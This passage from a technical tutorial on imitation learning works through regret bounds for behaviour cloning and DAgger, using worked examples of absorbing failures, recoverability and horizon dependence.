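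With the fair coin and H = 3, the hybrids that follow the learner for 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps have values of 3, 3/2, 1 and 7/8. The successive differences are 3/2, 1/2 and 1/8, which are the three terms of the first-error sum.

The match is exact for any ε. In s₁ at step t, the expert's value is H − t + 1, which action a preserves and action b reduces to 0. In s₂, no action loses any value. The copy is in s₁ at step t with probability (1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹ and takes b with probability ε, so the lemma's term for that step is ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹(H − t + 1). The lemma assigns the entire loss to the step where the copy takes b, even though the copy misses the reward at later steps.

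The lemma holds for any two policies, so one can also swap their roles. The average is then over the expert's states, which the demonstrations cover, but the loss from each mistake depends on how well the learner would act afterwards. For the fair coin, the three terms become 7/8, 3/4 and 1/2, with the same total of 17/8. Demonstrations alone are not enough to calculate the regret in either version, because the first depends on which states the learner will reach and the second on its future performance.

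### The most that one wrong action can cost

The recoverability parameter, μ, is the largest value of Vₜ(s) − Qₜ(s, a) over all steps, all actions and all states that the learner can reach. It is the most expected reward that one wrong action can cost if the expert acts from then on. Ross and colleagues, who call it u, prove that

regret ≤ μεH,

where ε is now the average error rate in the learner's own states. The bound follows from the lemma, because a correct action costs nothing and a wrong one costs at most μ.

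When failure is absorbing, a wrong action loses the entire remaining horizon. In Kosoy's problem, taking b at step t loses H − t + 1. This loss is largest at step 1, so μ = H and the bound becomes εH². With an error rate of 0.001 in both states and H = 100, the bound is 10, while the actual regret is 4.9. The bound is higher because it assigns each of the copy's mistakes the loss from a mistake at step 1.

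Because μ is a maximum, a single fatal action makes it large, however rarely the learner takes it. Suppose that a copy has an error rate of 0.001, that 1 in 100 of its mistakes is fatal, and that each of the others loses one step. At H = 100, its regret is about 0.15, a third of it from fatal mistakes, while the bound is 10. At H = 10,000, its regret is about 493, 98% of it from fatal mistakes. Over long horizons, the frequency of fatal mistakes matters more than the overall error rate.

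The value of μ also depends on the expert. A skilled pilot might bring a drone out of a spin in three steps, while a mediocre one would crash it. The same wrong action therefore does much less damage if the skilled pilot takes over afterwards than if the mediocre one does.

μ also depends on the choice of reward. Ross and colleagues note that μ is at most 1 if the cost on each step is whether the learner disagrees with the expert. The expert never disagrees with itself, so there are no further costs once it takes over. This measure is reasonable when the aim is to predict actions, but it can hide a crash. If the expert's recorded action after a crash is to do nothing, a learner that crashes its drone and then does nothing matches the expert and incurs no further cost.

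### Repair

Many failures fall between a lost step and a lost drone. Suppose that at the end of each step in which the agent earns nothing, including the step of the mistake, there is a probability q that someone repairs the damage and returns the agent to s₁. If m steps remain, counting the current one, the agent loses the current step for certain, the next with probability 1 − q, the one after with probability (1 − q)², and so on. A mistake therefore costs

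1 + (1 − q) + … + (1 − q)ᵐ⁻¹ = (1 − (1 − q)ᵐ)/q,

provided that the agent makes no further mistakes. With instant repair (q = 1) the cost is 1. As q approaches 0, it approaches m, the cost of an absorbing failure.

| Chance of repair per step (q) | Cost with 100 steps left | Cost with 1,000 steps left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 95 | 632 |
| 0.01 | 63 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

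The expected loss from one mistake cannot exceed 1/q, the average time to a repair when there is no time limit, so a failure is nearly absorbing only when 1/q is much longer than the remaining horizon. With ε = 0.001 and q = 0.1, the copy's regret grows in proportion to the horizon, from about 9.8 at H = 1,000 to 99 at H = 10,000. Without repair, it grows from 368 to 9,001.

Ross and colleagues give a bound of the same form for a broader class of problems. If the effect of the starting state fades at an exponential rate δ while the expert acts, μ is at most of order 1/(1 − e^(−δ)), which becomes 1/q when e^(−δ) = 1 − q. In *An Invitation to Imitation*, Bagnell (2015) therefore advises treating the horizon in these bounds as an effective horizon, such as how long a single mistake can propagate.

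The repairs in this example happen whatever the agent does. When recovery requires skill, a small μ is less reassuring, because μ is calculated as if the expert does the recovering. Suppose that one action in s₂ returns the agent to s₁ and earns the usual reward on the way. The expert knows this action, so μ = 1. But the expert never visits s₂, so the action is not in the demonstrations, and a copy that always picks some other action in s₂ will stay there. With ε = 0.001 in s₁ and H = 1,000, the copy loses 368, just as it would if s₂ were absorbing. The bound μεH still holds, because its ε is the copy's average error rate in the states the copy itself visits. That rate is 0.368, since the copy is wrong on every step it spends in s₂.

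*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) compares three problems of this kind, in which the expert can undo a mistake in one step, in k steps or never. A learner that can ask the expert about the states it reaches has regret of order εH in the one-step problem, kεH in the k-step problem and εH² in the unrecoverable one. Behaviour cloning can have regret of order εH² in all three. Good ways to recover from mistakes therefore help only a learner that has some way to find out about them.

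### The discounted version

With a discount factor γ and no fixed end, a mistake in s₁ costs 1/(1 − γ) from the step on which it happens, however late that is. Discounting this cost back to the start and adding over all possible times of the first error gives

regret = ε/[(1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − ε))].

When ε is much smaller than 1 − γ, the regret is close to ε/(1 − γ)². With ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the regret is 9.1 and the approximation gives 10. If each mistake lost only the reward from its own step, the regret would be ε/(1 − γ) = 0.1.

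The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), appears twice for the same reason that H does. A longer effective horizon gives the agent more chances to make a mistake that counts and more reward to lose from each one. In the discounted performance difference lemma, as *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) states it, one factor of 1/(1 − γ) multiplies an average over states. An absorbing failure contributes the other, because the loss being averaged can be as large as 1/(1 − γ).

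Discounting removes the factor of 1/2 that comes from the fixed horizon. In a 100-step episode, a mistake halfway through loses only about 50 steps. Murphy interprets discounting as a constant chance that the episode ends at each step. Under this interpretation, an agent that is still running always has 1/(1 − γ) steps left on average, so a late mistake, if it happens at all, loses as many steps on average as an early one.

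The same factor affects how much data a learner needs. *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* (Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues, 2026) cites a standard guarantee for behaviour cloning in which the number of recorded state-action pairs needed to keep the loss within a given limit grows with 1/(1 − γ)². Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies that number by 100.

### Assumptions about rewards, errors and what follows

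The quadratic growth depends on rewards that arrive throughout the episode. If a delivery drone instead earns 1 on its last step if it is still flying, and nothing before, a crash loses the same reward of 1 whenever it happens. The regret is then the probability of crashing during the episode, 1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ. With ε = 0.001, that is 0.095 at H = 100 and 0.63 at H = 1,000. Penalties increase the regret. If the agent receives −C instead of 0 on each step from the mistake onwards, every loss in the first-error sum is 1 + C times as large.

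The formula with a constant ε also assumes that each step has an independent chance of error. This suits a policy that chooses at random, or a task that constantly presents new situations. But a copy that has learned one fixed action for s₁ will take it every time. If the probability that it learned b is 0.001, it fails on the first step or never, and its expected regret is 0.001 × H, which is only 0.1 at H = 100.

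A "wrong action" is easiest to define when the expert always takes the same action in a given state. For experts who choose at random, Rajaraman and colleagues let ε be the average total variation distance between the expert's and the learner's action probabilities (half the sum of the absolute differences). The bound is again the smaller of εH² and H.

Finally, the first-error sum assumes that the agent earns nothing after its first mistake. For other problems with rewards between 0 and 1 and the same error probabilities in the expert's states, it gives an upper limit on the regret. But a problem can come close to that limit without any absorbing state. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen (2006), in which a program predicts a sequence one item at a time, using its own previous output as input. The expected number of wrong outputs is

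H/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)ᴴ⁺¹)/(4ε) + 1/2.

This formula describes a sequence with two possible outputs, where one error makes every later output wrong until a second error reverses it. With ε = 0.001 and H = 100, the program gets 4.7 outputs wrong on average, compared with 4.9 lost steps for an absorbing failure. The difference becomes clear only over longer horizons, as second errors become common. At H = 1,000 the figures are 284 and 368, and in the long run the program is wrong half the time.

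## Worst-case bounds for learning from demonstrations

When failures are absorbing, a learner that errs with a small probability ε on each step loses about εH²/2 relative to the expert. This calculation treats ε as given, but ε depends on the number of demonstrations and how well the learner uses them. A better learner might make fewer mistakes, or make them late in the episode, when they lose less reward. Whether any learner can avoid quadratic growth in H therefore depends on how much even the best one must lose after N demonstrations.

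### What the Ross and Bagnell bound leaves open

Ross and Bagnell's bound caps a copy's regret relative to the expert at the smaller of εH² and H, when both start from the same distribution of states. Because ε is an average over the states the expert visits, an engineer can estimate it by testing the copy's predictions on new recordings of the expert, without letting the copy act.

In Ross and Bagnell's example, the loss is of order εH², so no bound that uses ε alone can be better. But Rajaraman and colleagues point out that the imitating policy in this example errs with probability ε by assumption. If behaviour cloning gets a single demonstration of the same task, it matches the expert exactly. Kosoy's two-state problem has the same weakness, since one recorded step identifies the safe action.

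The example therefore shows how much harm a given error rate can do, but not that a learner must have that error rate. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, also note that Ross and Bagnell's bound does not include the number of demonstrations. Proving a lower bound that holds for every learner requires a task in which N demonstrations always leave out something important.

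### A task that N demonstrations cannot cover

Rajaraman and colleagues constructed such a task in 2020. It has |S| states, one of which is an absorbing failure state, b. At the start of the episode, and again after every correct action, the task draws the agent's state at random with these probabilities:

| State | Probability |
|---|---|
| Each of the \|S\| − 2 rare states | 1/(N + 1) |
| The common state | 1 − (\|S\| − 2)/(N + 1) |
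| The failure state, b | 0 |

In every state except b, the expert's action gives a reward of 1, and the next state is drawn afresh from the table. Any other action gives 0 and leads to b, where the agent earns 0 for the rest of the episode. The expert never enters b, so its total reward is H.

Rajaraman and colleagues pick the expert's action uniformly at random, separately for each state and step, and then keep it fixed. Seeing what the expert does in one rare state at step 40 therefore gives no information about what it does in another rare state, or even in the same state at step 41.

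The lower bound follows in four steps:

1. Each demonstration records one state at step t. A given rare state is missing from all N recordings of that step with probability (1 − 1/(N + 1))ᴺ, which is always slightly more than 1/e, or about 0.37.
2. When the copy runs, each rare state comes up at step t with probability 1/(N + 1), provided that the copy has not failed already. The probability that the copy meets a rare state with no recording for that step is therefore about (|S| − 2)/(e(N + 1)).
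3. In such a state, every learner has to guess. If there are |A| actions, the guess is wrong with probability 1 − 1/|A|. Multiplying this by the probability from step 2 gives an error rate, ε, that no learner can get below.
4. Both the draws and the expert's actions are independent from step to step, so this ε is constant and the sum over first errors applies. The loss is about εH²/2 while εH is small, and approaches H when εH is large.

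Since ε is of order |S|/N, the loss is of order |S|H²/N, or of order H if that is smaller. ("Of order" leaves out constant factors, such as the 1/e and the 1/2.)

The formal proof in the 2020 paper uses a rougher count that is easier to bound. It considers only episodes in which the copy meets an unrecorded state in the first half. With probability 1 − 1/|A|, the copy then guesses wrong and loses at least H/2. For an even H, this gives

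regret ≥ (1 − 1/|A|) × (H/2) × [1 − (1 − (|S| − 2)/(e(N + 1)))^(H/2)].

This loss is an average over all the experts that the random choice of actions could produce. A learner's loss cannot be below average for every expert, so it must lose at least this much with at least one of them. Which expert that is depends on the learner. A learner that always guesses the first action would do perfectly if the expert also took the first action in every unrecorded state, but it would do worse than average with many other experts.

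Rajaraman, Han and colleagues note that assuming the expert is optimal does not help the learner. The expert in this task already earns the highest possible reward on every step, but the demonstrations don't show which action earns that reward in a state they don't include.

### Ten rare states and a thousand demonstrations

Suppose there are 10 rare states, two actions, 1,000 demonstrations and a horizon of 100. At each step, each rare state occurs with probability 1/1,001 and is missing from the demonstrations of that step with probability 0.368. The learned policy therefore meets a state missing from the demonstrations with probability 0.0037 per step. It picks the wrong action in half of these cases, so its per-step error rate ε is about 0.0018.

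Over 100 steps, the copy has about a 17% chance of failing, and its average loss is 8.7 out of 100. The formal proof uses a rougher count, which guarantees a loss of at least 4.2. Any learner that repeats the recorded action in every state that has one loses 8.7 on average, whatever it does in other states, and no learner can do better.

A thousand demonstrations may not cover a task with only 12 states. The expert's action in a given state can differ at every step, so the learner has to know what to do in 10 rare states at each of 100 steps, which makes 1,000 combinations of state and step. About 368 of them never appear in the demonstrations.

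The probability 1/(N + 1) makes the task as hard as possible. A state causes a mistake only if it is missing from the recordings and then comes up when the copy runs. If it comes up with probability x per step, the probability of both is x(1 − x)ᴺ, which is largest at x = 1/(N + 1). A more common state would probably appear in the recordings, and a rarer one would hardly ever come up when the copy runs.

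The hardest task therefore changes with the number of demonstrations, N. The table compares the average loss when the designer adjusts the task to N with the loss when each rare state keeps a probability of 1/1,001.

| Demonstrations (N) | Loss if rare states have probability 1/(N + 1) | Loss if they have probability 1/1,001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.92 | 0.001 |

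In the fixed task, increasing the number of demonstrations from 1,000 to 10,000 almost eliminates the loss, because the demonstrations then cover nearly everything. The bound of order |S|H²/N describes the middle column, where each N has a different task that is hard for that N. Collecting more data for one particular task may therefore reduce the loss much faster than the bound suggests.

Longer tasks also need more demonstrations. With the same 10 rare states and two actions, keeping the worst-case loss near 5% takes about 1,800 demonstrations at H = 100 and about 18,000 at H = 1,000. Each demonstration is also ten times as long, so the total number of recorded steps grows a hundredfold.

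### Behaviour cloning does as well as possible

Behaviour cloning achieves the same rate in every task with |S| states and a deterministic expert. A copy that repeats the expert's action wherever it has a recording for that state and step, and acts arbitrarily elsewhere, can be wrong only where it has no recording. For any given state and step, the probability that the copy has no recording and then meets that state at that step is x(1 − x)ᴺ, as before. Rajaraman and colleagues show that this probability is at most 4/(9N) for every x.

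Adding up over all the states gives an average error rate of at most 4|S|/(9N). Inserting this into Ross and Bagnell's bound gives

average regret ≤ 4|S|H²/(9N), or H if that is smaller.

With 12 states, 1,000 demonstrations and H = 100, this upper bound is 53, while the copy in the example lost 8.7. The bound is higher mainly because it assumes that the copy never guesses right and that every mistake costs all 100 steps. But the upper and lower bounds grow in the same way with |S|, H and N, so in the worst case no learner can improve on behaviour cloning by more than a constant factor. Under these assumptions, any learner's worst-case loss therefore grows quadratically with H.

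The upper bound assumes that every guess is wrong, so it does not depend on the number of actions, even though more actions make a guess less likely to be right.

These bounds are averages over possible sets of demonstrations, and an unlucky set could leave out more than usual. Rajaraman and colleagues also prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most of order

|S|H²/N + √|S| × H² × log(H/δ)/N.

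The second term accounts for the chance of drawing unrepresentative demonstrations. It grows slowly as δ shrinks, and it is small compared with the first term when there are many states.

### Asking the expert during practice

Rajaraman and colleagues find that the lower bound is the same even if the learner practises for N episodes, instead of receiving N demonstrations, and can ask for the expert's action in every state it reaches. After practice, the learner has to act alone.

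To see why, suppose the learner is at step 20 of a practice episode and has asked for the expert's action. If it follows the advice, it moves to a fresh state and can ask again, so it learns what it would from watching a demonstration. If it does anything else, it enters b, where further answers are useless because no action has any effect. It then knows the expert's actions for 20 steps but can't learn them for the other 80. The most informative practice episode is therefore one in which the learner always follows the expert, and N such episodes contain the same information as N demonstrations.

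The same argument applies to DAgger, an algorithm in which the expert shows what to do in states the learner reaches. This helps when the expert can show how to recover from a mistake, but in this task recovery is impossible.

The comparison assumes equal numbers of episodes and doesn't count what happens during practice. A learner that experiments in this task wrecks a drone each time it takes a wrong action, but its regret depends only on the final policy. The result also doesn't apply to a learner that can still ask for help after practice. That learner would need to ask only when it reached an unrecorded state, which happens about once in three episodes in the worked example.

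### Experts who choose at random

If the expert sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, one recording is no longer enough to determine the expert's policy. Ross and Bagnell's bound still holds when error is measured by total variation distance, but this distance shrinks slowly as recordings accumulate. If the expert picks each side with probability 1/2, the fraction of left passes in 100 recordings typically differs from 1/2 by about 0.04, and halving this error takes four times as many recordings. The resulting bound on regret shrinks only as 1/√N, where N is the number of recordings, even in a task with a single state.

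Rajaraman and colleagues show that the average regret shrinks much faster than this. Their algorithm, MIMIC-EMP, chooses each action as often as it appears in the demonstrations for that state and step, and chooses uniformly at random if the demonstrations have no data there. A set of demonstrations can overstate or understate how often the expert takes an action, but the effects of these errors on expected reward cancel on average.

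They prove this with two imaginary policies. One repeats the action from the earliest recording of each state and step, and chooses at random where there is a gap. Averaged over all sets of demonstrations, it earns the same as MIMIC-EMP. The other policy is identical except that it fills each gap with an action drawn from the expert's own probabilities, and it earns the same on average as the expert. The two can earn different amounts only in episodes that reach a gap. This happens with probability at most |S|H ln(N)/N, where ln is the natural logarithm, and costs at most H. The average regret is therefore at most

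|S|H² ln(N)/N.

The extra factor of ln(N) is 6.9 for 1,000 demonstrations. With H = 100, the copy can lose at most 100, so this bound is useful only when it is below 100. With 12 states, that takes about 11,000 demonstrations, compared with about 530 for a deterministic expert. The lower bound doesn't have the ln(N) factor, so the true worst case for random experts could be anywhere between the two rates.

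Copies of the expert learned from different sets of demonstrations can perform very differently, which an average over those sets may not show. If the expert's first choice leads permanently to a good or a bad state, a copy that makes that choice with slightly wrong frequencies may do noticeably better or worse than the expert.

### Discounted worst cases

Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, study behaviour cloning with discounting using an example with two absorbing states. From the starting state, one action leads to a good state with a reward of 1 per step, and the other leads to a bad state with a reward of −1 per step. The expert chooses the good state with probability 0.9, and the cloned policy chooses it with probability 0.85.

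With γ = 0.99, the expert's value is 79.2 and the copy's is 69.3, a loss of 9.9. The loss is 0.1γ/(1 − γ), so raising γ to 0.999 increases it about tenfold, to 99.9. It therefore grows linearly with the effective horizon, not quadratically.

The square appears when one compares the loss with the average error. Xu and colleagues average the error over the expert's states, weighting each step by its share of the total discount. The agent is in the starting state for only the first step, so that state has a weight of 1 − γ. The total variation distance is 0.05 there and 0 in the absorbing states, where the agent's choices have no effect. At γ = 0.99, the average error is therefore 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005.

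For rewards between −1 and 1, their proof gives

regret ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ)²,

where ε is this average error. In the example, the bound is 10 and the actual loss is 9.9, so it is almost exactly tight. This is the discounted equivalent of a copy that makes all its mistakes on the first step.

The paper's main theorem instead measures error by the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. Xu and colleagues describe that version as tight too, but their example does not support this. The theorem gives a bound of about 295, although no two policies in the task can differ in value by more than 198. The bound also grows faster than the loss as γ approaches 1.

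Like Ross and Bagnell's example, this one is limited because it fixes the copy's error in advance. A learner that uses the recorded frequencies would choose the good state with probability 0.9 on average, so its average regret would be zero. With 100 recordings of the first choice, a frequency of 0.85 would be unlucky but not extraordinary. Rajaraman and colleagues likewise note in their 2021 paper that this lower bound applies to the step from prediction error to reward and is not a lower bound on every learner's loss.

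Sheebaelhamd and colleagues build on the 2020 construction to prove a discounted lower bound that applies to every learner. A discounted version of the task with rare states helps explain the rate. Suppose the expert's action in each state no longer depends on the step, and the learner has 1,000 independently sampled pairs of a state and the expert's action there. There are again two actions and 10 rare states, each with probability 1/1,001.

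On average, the recordings leave out 3.7 of the rare states, and the learner guesses wrong in half of these. A copy that is wrong in two rare states has a constant failure hazard of 2/1,001, which is its probability of failing on any step if it has not already failed. With γ = 0.99, it loses 16.7 out of a possible 100. Averaged over all possible recordings and guesses, the loss is 14.7. The hazard is of order |S|/N, so the earlier approximation for small error rates, ε/(1 − γ)², gives a loss of order |S|/(N(1 − γ)²).

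The theorem is about learning from several experts with different priorities, such as one driver who values speed and another who values safety. The learner can pool their recordings in states where they agree, but must treat them separately where they disagree. Suppose two drivers provide the same number of recordings, visit the same states equally often, and agree in 990 out of 1,000 states. Pooling then roughly halves the upper bound on the loss, because the learner can use each driver's recordings for most of what it needs to copy the other. Both the upper and lower bounds still contain the factor 1/(1 − γ)², however much the experts agree.

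In these discounted bounds, N counts independent state-action pairs, whereas in the episodic bounds it counts whole demonstrations. If each demonstration supplied 1/(1 − γ) such pairs, the worst-case loss for a given number of demonstrations would grow only in proportion to 1/(1 − γ). Growth this slow is possible because the expert follows the same policy at every step, so a pair recorded at one step is useful at all the others.

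### What the quadratic lower bound assumes

The episodic lower bound relies heavily on an expert who can act differently in the same state at different steps. In the worked example, 1,000 demonstrations contain 100,000 recorded states, but only 1,000 are relevant to any one step. If the expert always acted the same way in a given state, the chance that a particular rare state was missing from all 100,000 would be about e⁻¹⁰⁰, and the loss would be almost zero.

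The number of states must also be finite, and what the expert does in one state must give no information about another. If every possible camera image counts as a state, |S| is so large that the upper bound is useless for any realistic number of demonstrations. A useful guarantee then needs some restriction on how the expert might behave. For example, Xu and colleagues assume the expert's policy is deterministic and belongs to a known list of candidates. Their bound for the discounted setting replaces |S| with the logarithm of the number of candidates. With a million candidates, a million independent state-action pairs, rewards between −1 and 1, and γ = 0.99, behaviour cloning loses at most 0.34 with 95% confidence, compared with a maximum value of 100.

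The learner must not know the transition probabilities. In the task with rare states, a learner that knew them could identify the expert's action, since it is the only one that doesn't lead to b.

Rewards lie between 0 and 1 on every step, so an early failure can reduce the total reward by almost H. If the only reward were 1 for surviving to the end, the loss in the worked example would be only 0.17, and the worst case in that task would be of order |S|H/N.

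## When imitation avoids quadratic growth

When failure is absorbing, no learner can guarantee a loss below order |S|H²/N from N demonstrations, or below order H if that is smaller. This lower bound assumes that mistakes are permanent, that the expert may act differently in the same state at different steps, and that the learner doesn't know where its actions lead. Dropping any one of these assumptions can make the loss grow more slowly with H. Continuous actions and an expert who makes mistakes can make the growth exponential.

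### Recoverable mistakes

A cloned policy may be unable to recover from a mistake simply because the expert never made that mistake. DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), the algorithm of Ross and colleagues, fills this gap by collecting the expert's advice in the states that the learner reaches:

1. Record the expert and train a policy on the recordings.
2. Run that policy, and have the expert name the right action in every state it visits.
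3. Add these answers to the data and train a new policy on everything collected.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

The expert can also control the agent part of the time in early rounds, because a poor policy visits many states that a better one never will. Ross and colleagues found that the simplest version, in which the expert controls only the first round, often works best.

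In the version of Kosoy's problem where one action leads back from s₂ to s₁ but never appears in the demonstrations, a cloned policy with an error rate of 0.001 in s₁ lost 368 of 1,000 steps on average. Under DAgger, each practice episode has a 63% chance of reaching s₂, where the learner needs only one answer from the expert to learn the way back. After that, each mistake loses only one step, so the average loss falls to about one step, even if the learner errs in s₁ as often as before.

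Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, give DAgger's regret as at most of order

μH log|Π|/N.

Here N is the number of practice episodes, Π is the policy class (the set of policies the learner can choose from), |Π| is its size, log is the natural logarithm, and μ is the recoverability parameter. The expert must be deterministic and belong to Π. This bound is the earlier μεH, where ε, the error rate in the learner's own states, is of order log|Π|/N. For a learner that can choose any action in each state at each step, *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) gives the bound μ|S|H/N. With μ = 3 and H = 100, this is 3% of the bound for behaviour cloning.

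When failure is absorbing, μ can be as large as H, because the expert's answers cannot help an agent that cannot leave s₂. The second bound then becomes |S|H²/N again.

### Policies shared across time steps

Foster and colleagues avoid quadratic growth, even when mistakes are permanent, by measuring the probability that the learner disagrees with the expert at least once in an episode, rather than the average error per step. The learner earns what the expert earns in any episode where it never disagrees, and otherwise loses at most R, the largest total reward possible in an episode. Its regret is therefore at most R times the probability of ever disagreeing.

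The probability that the learner ever disagrees with the expert is the same along the expert's path and the learner's. If both policies fly through the same gusts of wind, they visit the same states until their first disagreement, so either both paths contain a disagreement or neither does. The average error rate, however, can differ between the two paths. In the example above, the cloned policy's error rate is 0.001 in the states the expert visits and 0.368 in the states it visits itself, but its probability of ever disagreeing is 0.63 on both paths. Demonstrations are therefore enough to estimate this probability, although they don't show what happens after a mistake.

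The improvement over quadratic growth comes from how quickly demonstrations rule out policies that would ever disagree. Counting disagreements this way is not enough on its own. With a fixed error rate of 0.001 in Kosoy's problem, the probability of ever disagreeing is still about 0.1 at H = 100, and the resulting bound of 9.5 is only slightly below εH² = 10.

Suppose every policy in Π is deterministic, and the learner picks one that matches all the recorded actions. A policy that disagrees with the expert in a fraction p of episodes matches N independent demonstrations with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−pN). For p = 0.02 and N = 1,000, that is about 2 in a billion. Even among a million such policies, the chance that any survives is below 0.2%. In general, with probability at least 1 − δ, every surviving policy disagrees in at most a fraction log(|Π|/δ)/N of episodes, so

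regret ≤ R log(|Π|/δ)/N.

The horizon appears only through R and, possibly, |Π|.

The main theorem covers learners whose policies may be random. It uses log-loss behaviour cloning, which picks the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest probability. (Language models learn to predict text in the same way.) The proof measures the difference between two policies by the squared Hellinger distance, the sum of (√p − √q)² over all possible episodes, where p and q are the probabilities that the two policies give an episode. It then has three steps:

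1. The transition probabilities are the same for every policy, so the policy that best explains the actions also best explains whole episodes. Standard results on maximum likelihood then put its squared Hellinger distance from the expert at no more than 2 log(|Π|/δ)/N, with probability at least 1 − δ.
2. For a deterministic expert, the probability of ever disagreeing along the learner's path is at most four times this distance.
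3. The probability is the same along the expert's path, and the regret is at most R times as large.

Multiplying these gives 8R log(|Π|/δ)/N. Foster and colleagues state it with a slightly larger logarithm:

regret ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ)/N.

With a million policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the learner loses at most 14% of R, however long the episode is. When every step can earn a reward of 1, R = H and the bound on the loss grows linearly with H.

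After an absorbing failure, the learner still loses the reward from the rest of the horizon H. But if a policy errs independently at each step, a longer demonstration is more likely to expose a disagreement with the expert, so the per-step error rate of policies that match all the demonstrations shrinks in proportion to 1/H. If a policy's errors are concentrated in a few episodes, this rate need not shrink, but most episodes contain no errors.

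### Why the quadratic lower bound still holds

The linear bound assumes that log|Π| does not grow with the horizon H. This is true if the policy is the same at every step, and approximately true if one neural network of fixed size controls all the steps. With |S| states and |A| actions, there are |A|^|S| deterministic policies that stay the same at every step. If the policy can differ at every step, there are |A|^(|S|H), so log|Π| is H times as large.

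The task with rare states had 12 states and two actions, so there are 4,096 possible policies if the same policy is used at every step, and log|Π| is 8.3. If the policy can change at every step, log|Π| rises to 832 at H = 100 and 8,318 at H = 1,000. The table gives the simpler bound, R log(|Π|/δ)/N, for N = 100,000 demonstrations, δ = 0.05 and R = H.

| Horizon (H) | Maximum loss, same policy at every step | Maximum loss, separate policy for each step |
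|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.011 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 83 |

A tenfold increase in the horizon multiplies the first bound by 10 and the second by almost 100. Foster and colleagues' result is therefore consistent with Rajaraman and colleagues' lower bound, which applies to an expert that chooses its actions separately for every step.

In general, no method can guarantee better than linear growth, even without absorbing failures. Foster and colleagues prove a lower bound of order H/N for a problem with two states, two actions, two possible policies and μ = 1. The bound holds even if the learner knows the transitions and can question the expert during practice.

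In one simple problem, an episode starts in a rare state with probability 1/(N + 1) and otherwise in a common one, and the agent stays in its starting state throughout. The two possible experts differ only in the rare state. N demonstrations miss that state with probability about 0.37, and the learner then has to guess what the expert does there. If it guesses wrong and later starts in that state, it makes the mistake on all H steps. Its average loss is about 0.18H/N, although each mistake affects only one step. Practice would not help much, because practice episodes rarely start in the rare state either.

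When the policy is shared across steps, DAgger's bound is no better than that of log-loss cloning unless μ is below 1, and if μ = H it is worse by a factor of H. This is a weakness of the analysis, not of querying the expert. In *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024), Li and Zhang show that a variant in which the expert labels whole episodes needs no more data than cloning, even without recoverability. With separate policies for each step, Foster and colleagues show that DAgger can replace the factor R in the cloning bound with μ, up to logarithmic factors. DAgger therefore helps most when mistakes are recoverable and the expert's behavior at one step gives no information about its behavior at the others.

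In practice, most imitation learners share a policy across steps, and many still do better when they can query the expert. Foster and colleagues suggest several reasons. The expert's first action may be hard to copy but easy to correct one step later. Or there may be a state the expert never visits where its answer would reveal its whole policy. A learner that deliberately visits that state can identify the expert after a few episodes, even if μ = H, but DAgger does not deliberately visit it.

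### Imperfect fits and random experts

The linear bound also requires that Π contain the expert. If even the best policy in Π has an average error rate of ε, the loss of ordinary behaviour cloning can include a term of order RHε, which is again εH² when R = H. More data cannot remove this term, because no policy in the class is good enough. Stopping training early can have the same effect. Log-loss cloning keeps its guarantee if training ends close enough to the best achievable log loss, or if some policy in Π matches the expert closely over whole episodes. Both conditions are stricter than a low average error.

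Experts who choose at random are harder to copy. Foster and colleagues' bound then contains a term of order √(σ² log|Π|/N), where σ² measures how much the expert's random choices affect its expected reward. In the worst case σ is of order H, and the regret is of order H√(log|Π|/N). This still grows linearly with H, but it falls more slowly as demonstrations accumulate than with a deterministic expert. To keep the regret below a fixed number of steps, the learner needs demonstrations in proportion to H² rather than H.

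Suppose the expert's first action leads permanently to a good state or a bad one, each with probability 1/2. The frequency of good choices in N demonstrations has a standard deviation of 1/(2√N), so copying it changes the total reward by about H/(2√N). Reducing this change to one step's reward requires 2,500 demonstrations at H = 100 and 250,000 at H = 1,000. The faster rate for MIMIC-EMP applies only to the average over many sets of demonstrations, and a learner normally has just one set. Foster and colleagues prove that for some problems with three states, every learner has at least a 1 in 8 chance of losing an amount of order σ/√N, even if it can query the expert.

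If no single action raises or lowers the expected reward by more than a constant, the required number of demonstrations grows only linearly with H. An absorbing failure usually violates this condition.

### Experiments with longer horizons

Foster and colleagues tested log-loss cloning in four environments. In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged figure learns to walk by controlling six continuous variables. Beamrider is an Atari game with nine actions and screen images as input. In both, the experts always took their preferred action. The learners started from random weights and used the same kind of network as the expert, so the policy class contained the expert.

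The experiments used horizons H from 50 to 500 steps, with rewards rescaled so that the expert earned at most 1 per episode on average. The rescaled regret stayed roughly constant in Walker2d and fell slightly in Beamrider, whereas quadratic growth would have made it about ten times as large at H = 500 as at H = 50. The decrease in Beamrider probably occurred because longer episodes contain more recorded actions.

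In the third environment, Car, a car moves forward one row per step and can change lanes to avoid obstacles. If it hits one, it enters an absorbing failure state. It earns a reward of 1 only if it reaches the goal. Regret rose slightly with the horizon.

In the language task, a small six-layer transformer learned to complete strings of three kinds of brackets so that every bracket closes in the right order. Regret clearly increased with the number of symbols required, even though one network produced all of them. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task, since longer strings require a more complicated policy. The size of the expert network's weights, their rough measure of complexity, increased with H, and much more so for brackets than for Car. This fits the theory, but it shows that sharing a network across steps does not guarantee a fixed log|Π|.

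### Known transitions

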